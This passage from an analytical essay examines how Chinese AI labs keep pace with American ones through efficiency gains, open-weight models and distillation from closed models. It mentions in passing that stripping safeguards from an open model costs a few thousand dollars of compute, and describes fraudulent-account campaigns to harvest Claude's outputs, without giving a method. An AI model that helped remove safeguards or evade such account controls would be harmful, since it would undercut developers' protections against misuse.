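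The author's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This is lower than 60 because it allows for other evidence and for faults in the method.

### Objections and replies

A critic in the comments first attributed the result to two outliers, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, it would be easy to match them with less compute, and the result would say little about how much compute it takes to match GPT, Claude or Gemini. When the author repeated the analysis without Llama and Grok, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models hadn't driven the result, but thought it telling that one or two data points could move the average so much.

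The critic also objected that the yearly fall ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score, which casts doubt on the method. The author agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but replied that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate that people had been quoting. This seems right, because the data are fairly good evidence against a threefold rate, even though they are poor evidence for a 60-fold rate over a 16-fold one.

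Tuning to benchmarks is a more serious problem, and the author conceded it. Developers of later models have had more time to prepare for a given test, and more of its questions may have leaked into their training data. This would make later models appear to need less compute to match earlier ones than they actually do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much tuning models for benchmarks inflates their measured capabilities. They compared models' capabilities on benchmarks that leading labs report with their capabilities on benchmarks that the labs ignore. The scores were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In their formula, a 0.12-unit increase is equivalent to about doubling the compute. If all of that tuning had happened within one year, a true eightfold fall in the compute needed to match a capability would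 have looked like a 16-fold fall.

The author and the critic each forecast the least compute that anyone would have used to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 a year earlier with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Yearly fall | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
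| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 13-fold | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |

The date has passed, but the forecasts are hard to score because that requires a good estimate of the compute used for a small recent model, and the model's score on the 2025 version of an index whose tests the author expected to change. The result wouldn't settle much anyway. Despite their long argument about method, the author and the critic expected nearly the same thing, and the critic's whole interval lies inside the author's.

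A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter surveyed the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The researcher's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the threefold estimate, this guess includes post-training. Tenfold seems a reasonable working figure, although the real rate could easily be half or double that.

### Where the savings come from

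A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter guessed that AI methods become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The researcher doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain such a large gain. Better data probably accounts for much of the rest.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, puts the gain from better core algorithms since 2018 at probably less than tenfold in total, not counting the transformer itself. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The essay suggests, as a rough guess, that this 600-fold saving breaks down as

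6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

Excluding hardware gains, that is a 100-fold saving over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The example is a reason to doubt the highest estimates, though GPT-2 was very weak by 2025 standards and the rate may differ for stronger models.

A country that wants to learn lawfully can save on algorithms more easily than on data. An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy once somebody has described it. Good data is expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A follower must also pay for its own data, except for whatever it can get from the outputs of other models.

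Some of the measured progress may also depend on increasing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Since the advantage grows with scale, a developer can appear to be inventing better methods when it is only using the same method in larger runs.

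Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept enlarging their training runs, but only 155 times as efficient for a developer whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance would have halved every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. A follower with a fixed supply of chips might therefore gain much less from new methods than the usual estimates suggest.

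This evidence is rather limited. The paper's largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Most of the gain also comes from switching to the transformer, which every serious developer did years ago.

### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose the leader trains a model with F FLOP, and the follower can afford only F ÷ r. If the compute needed to match the model falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is F ÷ gᵗ. The follower can match the model when this equals F ÷ r, so

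t = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

The table gives the wait in months.

| Leader's compute advantage (r) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 times | 37 | 23 | 15 | 10 |

For a tenfold compute disadvantage, the wait is about two years on the oldest estimate of g and seven months on the highest. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the compute gap, so going from a tenfold to a 30-fold disadvantage adds 12 months if g is 3 and three months if g is 60.

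The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **The follower's budget stays the same.** If its compute grows by a factor of h each year, g × h takes the place of g. With fivefold growth and a tenfold disadvantage, the wait falls from 10 months to six if g is 16.
- **The follower has the best methods as soon as anybody does.** The estimates of g follow whichever developer was most efficient at the time. This may not be too far off for China, since DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp was itself among the most efficient models of 2025.
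- **Compute is the only obstacle.** A follower also needs data and engineers, and the training itself may take months.
- **The fall is smooth.** In practice a good new method arrives all at once, and the follower may wait a long time for the next one.

The formula can also be used to estimate g from a measured lag. The average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025 was seven months. If Chinese labs had a tenth of the leader's compute and their supply grew fivefold a year, a seven-month lag would require a g of about 10, which matches the researcher's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter. If their compute didn't grow, g would need to be above 50. So if Chinese compute was growing quickly, ordinary catch-up progress could explain the lag without espionage. The calculation can't rule out espionage, though, since a lab could have stolen some of the methods.

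### Why cheaper imitation doesn't close the gap

A follower that can match last year's best model for a tenth of the price has not necessarily gained on the leader, because the leader can use the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Developers also get more performance for the same investment, which the paper calls the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spenders too.

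In one illustration, a large company, a smaller one and an individual each have a fixed budget for training models. As training becomes more efficient, the large company is the first to reach a new capability. The smaller company can afford to match it later, and eventually the individual can too. By then, the large company has capabilities that the other two can't yet afford.

The capability formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues use makes the same point exactly. If the leader has r times the follower's compute and both have the same methods, then

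leader's capability − follower's capability = k × ln(r)

The gap does not depend on b, the quality of the methods, so it stays the same as the methods improve. With a k of 0.168 and a tenfold compute advantage, the gap is 0.39 units. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so the follower is about eight months behind. If k is between 0.12 and 0.20, the lag is between six and ten months.

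Cheaper imitation therefore supports the claim that a follower can match the leader's capabilities without stealing. But it is no reason to expect the lag to shrink, let alone to expect the follower to overtake the leader.

Pilz and colleagues write that the gap between richer and poorer developers would narrow if performance reached a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them further. In many uses of AI, a cheap model could end up doing the job as well as an expensive one. But a small advantage can be worth a lot when two systems compete directly, as in financial trading, and military uses might well resemble trading more than digit reading.

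The gap would widen if the leader's spending grew faster than the follower's. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, an increase that few other developers could have matched. The gap would also widen if the leader kept its best methods to itself, because b would be higher for the leader and no longer drop out of the formula.

All of this assumes developers can use only models they train themselves. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a big developer can remove the cost barrier altogether by publishing a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023.

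## What openly released weights give a follower

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any follower can lawfully obtain what it would otherwise have to steal or build itself. This can save a lot of time. If the compute needed to match a model falls tenfold a year, a country with a hundredth of the leader's compute must wait two years before it can train an equal model. If the leader publishes the weights, the country can have the model the same day, although it still needs chips to run it.

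### What a download saves

The most obvious saving is the cost of the pre-training run. DeepSeek has published its chip costs for its pre-trained model V3 and for R1, the reasoning model it made from V3, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The table compares DeepSeek's costs with what a lab would pay if it downloaded V3 and did the same post-training.

| Step | From nothing | On a downloaded base |
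|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Unpublished, perhaps more than the final run | Few |
| Pre-training | $5.3 million | Nothing |
| Post-training | $294,000 | $294,000 |

Even without counting experiments, the second lab would pay only about a twentieth as much. Neither column includes salaries or data.

DeepSeek may well have spent more on experiments for V3 than on the final training run. If it used much more compute on them, as MiniMax and Zhipu did, V3 cost well over $10 million in total. Someone who downloads the model gets the working design without paying for the failed ones. But the files contain no record of the failures, so a lab that later designs its own model may have to repeat some of them.

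The architecture is visible in the files, down to the number and size of the layers. The leading Chinese model families all use a mixture of experts, a design that divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, give the sizes of four of them:

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Weights active for each token (billions) |
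|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 |
| Qwen3 (largest) | 235 | 22 |

Training compute depends on the active weights, so Kimi K2 needs about a thirtieth of the compute of a same-sized model that uses all its weights for every token. The French company Mistral had used the design earlier, but Meinhardt and colleagues single out DeepSeek's version as particularly effective. A follower that copies it knows in advance that it works at a large scale. That may save only a modest amount of compute, though, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3's settings.

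The follower can also use the downloaded weights as a base for its own post-training. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 72-billion-weight model on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18,000 times as much. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than this simple further training because the model must generate many attempts at each problem.

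A developer can adapt an open model in days rather than months, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. In a November report written with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from an open model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

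### What a release leaves out

The developers of all four model families in the table published weights, architecture, some code and a technical report. DeepSeek's report on R1 came out two days after the model, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 came out two and a half weeks after the model. But developers rarely publish the training data or training code.

The missing training data probably matters most. A competent lab can often rebuild code from a good technical report, but it can't rebuild trillions of tokens of carefully selected text from a description. Better data also seems to account for much of the recent efficiency gains.

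A follower can therefore change a downloaded model but can't easily make its successor. A country that builds its national model on Qwen3 can repeat its post-training on the next Qwen at little cost if Alibaba releases the weights. If Alibaba keeps them closed, the country must stay with an ageing model, find another supplier or learn to do pre-training itself, which it has never practised.

Licences may also restrict what a follower does with a model. DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, but it released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Kimi K2's licence requires attribution only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Terms have since begun to tighten, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users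 to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms matter to companies that a developer can sue, but they are unlikely to stop a foreign army.

### From Llama to Qwen

The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese labs responded to both shocks by building on Meta's Llama.

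A Chinese lab could take Llama's weights and train them further on Chinese text, or it could take only the architecture and pre-train its own model. Pre-training costs far more, but the lab learns how to run a large training project, so it depends less on the next open release.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, which is very little data. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had the file. Meta called the model outdated. The case is better evidence that the army wanted to use open models than that Llama gave it an important capability.

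Since then the best open models have come from China. Luong, using Epoch AI's database, counts 32 Chinese open models up to 2022 and 337 up to 2025. The American count was still higher, rising from 213 to 622. But in September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and 63% of the new adapted models on the site that month were based on Chinese ones.

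In December 2025, 22 Chinese releases ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The gap looks much smaller on the Artificial Analysis index, which uses tests instead of votes. Only three of the 22 beat gpt-oss-120b there, according to the scores that Meinhardt and colleagues list.

### How Chinese laboratories use one another's releases

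Chinese labs now have good Chinese open models to build on. ByteDance's small model for describing videos, which was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025, was made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Shanghai AI Lab adapted another Qwen model to control robots. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and reported that one of the Qwen versions outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. The full R1, however, is built on DeepSeek's own V3.

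The Chinese scholars Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, whom Luong cites, argue that open release lets developers explore more technical paths and share the costs. Suppose ten labs can each run ten large experiments. If they divide the work and publish everything, each can learn from up to a hundred experiments instead of only its own ten, some of which other labs may also be running. Real labs compete and publish selectively, so the gain is smaller, but it could still partly make up for having fewer chips.

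Newcomers have risen fast. Gul reports that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within 12 months had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Open releases are a plausible reason for this speed, though Xiaomi also had plenty of money and engineers.

American labs also learn from Chinese releases and papers. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts models and written-out reasoning, though it invented neither, and says both are now standard among leading models.

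### Third countries and American companies

A country that can't afford a frontier training run gains more from a good open model than China does. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) describes 50 government-backed projects to build language models outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 train models from scratch, 19 start from an open model, and four do both.

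Llama was still the most common base model at the end of 2025, with 14 of the 36 disclosed uses. Qwen had five. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have models built on Llama. But Qwen gained a new project in every quarter of 2025, including K2-Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 for its flagship model. Chavez estimates that if Qwen kept up that pace, Chinese models could be the base for about a quarter of new government-backed models by the end of 2027.

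Many American companies also build on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) says that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has also built its products on Chinese models. An investor at Andreessen Horowitz roughly estimated that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese base models. That seems too high for start-ups in general and probably describes only those that use open models.

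Price is one reason to use an open model. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no open model that could compete on both price and performance.

The Chinese state uses open models too. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had integrated local versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. Local data offices and technical partners fine-tuned the models and sent feedback to DeepSeek. An agency can run an open model on its own servers without sending confidential data to a company. Doing this would be difficult with a closed model, and practically impossible if the model were American.

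### The level of the best release

A follower that could train a model of level *S* by itself, when the best open model is at level *O*, can have whichever is better:

capability available = max(*S*, *O*)

The download adds nothing if *S* is already as high as *O*. The leading Chinese labs are in about this position, because they make the best open models themselves. Moonshot, for example, had no better open model to download when it released the weights of Kimi K3, which Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* called the largest open-weight model ever.

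American open releases therefore can't explain why the best Chinese lab was only months behind the American frontier in 2026, though they help explain how Chinese labs got started in 2023. Chinese releases help explain why so many Chinese companies stay close to the best Chinese lab. Chinese labs have to close the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one by other means, such as their own research, training on the outputs of closed models, or theft.

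A follower can improve an open model through post-training, so *O* isn't a strict limit. R1, for example, was much better at reasoning than V3. But the owner of a better base model can use the same post-training methods, and will usually stay ahead unless the follower has better ideas or data.

The best openly released models have improved quickly, at least at hacking. Kimi K3 had failed to take over Chrome's software engine in the British and American government tests. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone who downloaded Zhipu's model got that ability without training anything.

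### Companies that have stopped releasing their best models

Meta published two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 but held back the most powerful, Behemoth. It has also kept its newer model, Muse Spark, closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, after safety reviews found high chemical and biological risks before safeguards were applied. Luong also attributes Meta's change of course to Chinese labs, DeepSeek in particular, having used Llama's architecture to speed up their own work.

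Chavez reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach. Since Llama and Qwen together account for over half of the disclosed base models in government-backed projects, a country that relied on them could soon have to find an alternative. Switzerland, Spain and the European Union already have projects that build models from scratch.

Other companies have become more open. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. OpenAI published two open-weight models that August, its first since GPT-2, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. The leaders still keep their best work closed to followers.

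### China's draft export controls

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to giving foreigners access through a website or app.

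China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. A new open release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the ministry promised reporters that it would issue these automatically, more or less on filing (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026). The draft would ban exports of some technology entirely, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

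A social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). So the draft still allows open release, but it gives Beijing advance notice of releases and a procedure it could later tighten.

Leaders of Chinese labs said at a Shanghai conference in the summer that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that the agreement on open weights may be less durable than the labs believe. Stricter rules would hurt third countries first. A file that dozens of competing companies can download is hard to keep inside one country, so the rules would also make it harder for Chinese labs to learn from one another.

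### American policy

The American government has encouraged domestic open models since its 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats them as important to American leadership. It has been less sure what to do about Chinese ones. In July 2026 officials were considering limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed companies.

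*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October there was no general ban, and the department had not listed any lab for distilling American models. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 but still made the open model that worried the House committee in September. The committee's November report recommends building an American alternative, finding out which Chinese models are in use and punishing illicit extraction from American models.

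Governments have few ways to control a model after its release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

### Whether openness helps the releasing country

One side of the policy dispute argues that open release gives away capability. Developers can't monitor how people use an open model, and CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, observes that closed companies spend heavily to stop anyone from stealing or exporting their weights. Publishing the weights would make that spending pointless. Llama's early use in China supports this side, as does an attack in South Korea in autumn 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool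 running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions.

The other side holds that a country leads by having everybody else build on its technology. Nvidia, Palantir and Meta were among the companies that warned against "premature restrictions" in an open letter in July (Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models increase competition, lower costs and free customers from dependence on a single provider, but it concedes that nobody can take back released weights. Brookings published a stronger claim, that policies impeding American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to the country's AI leadership. Some signatories have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips for running open models,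 and Meta signed even though it was keeping its own newest model closed.

China's experience is the best test so far of whether releasing models openly helps the country that releases them. By the end of 2025 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and Alibaba could study any of them. But Luong's method of counting derivatives includes compressed copies and merged models, so many are probably not improvements. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba no data unless it chooses to. Downloads also haven't brought Chinese companies most of the world's users. A RAND study that Luong cites found that American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025.

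Wide adoption may still give the releasing country influence. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports followed by "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. CNAS (2026) warns that dependence on Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thinks Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted them uncritically. This leverage is limited because Beijing can't switch off a model that a foreign company has already downloaded, though it can withhold the next one.

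The two sides disagree less about particular releases. An American open model gives Chinese labs little if it is weaker than the best Chinese model, and it could still win users for the United States. Releasing a stronger model would help those labs much more. When Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot still needed nearly five months at its usual pace to reach the level of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights that day, Moonshot would have gained those months, and so would every other lab that could run the model.

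## Training on another model's outputs

A company that keeps its weights private still sells its model's answers, and a follower can train its own model on them. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the replies. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as it learned to predict ordinary text in pre-training. Developers usually throw out bad answers before training, which is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

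Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for leading labs to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

### What a closed teacher withholds

Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. Before a language model writes each word, it calculates a probability for every possible next word. In the original sense of distillation, the student learns from all of these probabilities. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate them, but a customer of a closed model normally gets only the text.

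Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The rash is probably caused by", and gives measles a probability of 60%, rubella 25% and everything else 15%. A student that sees only the text learns that the next word was "measles". One that sees the probabilities also learns that rubella was a reasonable guess. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* is the student's, training tries to minimise one of these quantities:

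text only: −log *q*(the word the teacher wrote)

full probabilities: −Σ *p*(word) × log *q*(word), summed over all possible words

Averaged over enough sampled answers, the first quantity equals the second, so a model can eventually learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs far more examples. A developer who has the weights can get the exact 25% for rubella at once, while one who has only text would have to ask the same question roughly 470 times to estimate it to within about two percentage points.

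A lab that owns the teacher model can also train the student alongside it. Meta did this with some of its Llama 4 models, so the smaller model was trained on as much data as the larger one. Epoch AI thinks this would be much harder for an outside lab with little compute. The best American models are closed, so Chinese labs that want to learn from them have to use a less efficient kind of distillation.

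### From copying style to copying reasoning

An early experiment made distillation look cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest Llama model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost under $600 to make. When the researchers compared the two models' answers blind, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

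Two months later, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023). They trained student models of several sizes on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the students nearly as good as ChatGPT. But more targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, but had gained little of its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

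Alpaca learned from short answers, whereas a reasoning model writes out its working, which gives a student much more to learn from. In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in total, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Active weights (billions) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
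|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student comes close to R1 on the easier mathematics test but scores nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on the harder one. On GPQA, it scores not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. So a follower can copy a narrow skill into a very small model, but needs a large one to copy broad ability.

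DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, without training it on another model's outputs. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one, so distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone, at least for a model of this size.

### How much compute distillation saves

By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-weight student on R1's answers took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-thousandth of what R1 took. But the student was built on an existing base model. If Alibaba pre-trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-weight version, that took another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as R1's whole training. DeepSeek didn't have to do this pre-training itself because Alibaba had released the weights.

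A fairer test compares the pre-training compute that distilled and ordinary models need to reach the same score. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. These results differ so much that it is risky to generalise from either benchmark.

Epoch AI therefore looked for cases where a student kept about 95% of the teacher's performance across many kinds of task. The evidence is thin:

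- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving.
- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer weights than their teachers. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do clearly worse on some tests, especially those that need a lot of factual recall.

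Training on fewer tokens and using fewer weights are different savings, and neither translates directly into a compute saving. In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which was roughly the size of the American labs' compute advantage. A threefold reduction saves about five months for a follower whose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which is a substantial share of any lag measured in 2026.

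### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic made its first detailed allegations on 23 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext. The last column of the table converts the exchanges into tokens at about 10,000 each, the figure suggested by the researcher Nathan Lambert.

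| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 288 |

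SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, puts the total at at least 44.8 million. It stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has a stake because it competes with the accused companies and supports chip export controls.

If the counts are right, every company except DeepSeek collected far more than the four billion tokens that DeepSeek had used to train the Qwen models. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected three times as much. The 288 billion tokens attributed to Alibaba would cost only about $1.4 million at GPT-5.2's January 2026 price of $4.81 per million tokens.

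Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to collect Claude's outputs before MiniMax had released the model it was training on them. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers who train on another model's outputs evidently gain a good deal from using the newest model.

The American government then made its own accusations. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge in a joint advisory on distillation. They also accused StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "critical core" of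 the six accused companies' development, not a supplement to it.

Release dates limit how much some of the alleged distillation could have helped. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, too late for its answers to have affected most of the training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. They could still have improved the last stages of post-training, and the agencies also list many older American models that Moonshot distilled. The agencies name GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models distilled to train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but both came out months after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions.

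### Replies from China

The accused companies have mostly not answered the substance of the charges. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment before publication. Alibaba also had not replied to the state-owned Global Times when the newspaper reported the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

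DeepSeek had given a partial answer earlier, writing in its R1 paper that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such pages could pick up some of a rival's abilities without anyone intending it. The explanation doesn't cover post-training, where deliberate distillation would matter most.

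Chinese researchers have openly described some of this training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article of 17 November, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on American models' answers.

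A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a lab could pay for a hard answer once and reuse it to train every later student model. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, though Reuters found no government document instructing companies to distil American models.

These documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence that it produced the best Chinese models, since many of the examples involve small student models or teacher models that were already old. Meituan, for example, used GPT-4o in a paper from February 2026.

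### How much of China's progress it explains

American and Chinese accounts differ most on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

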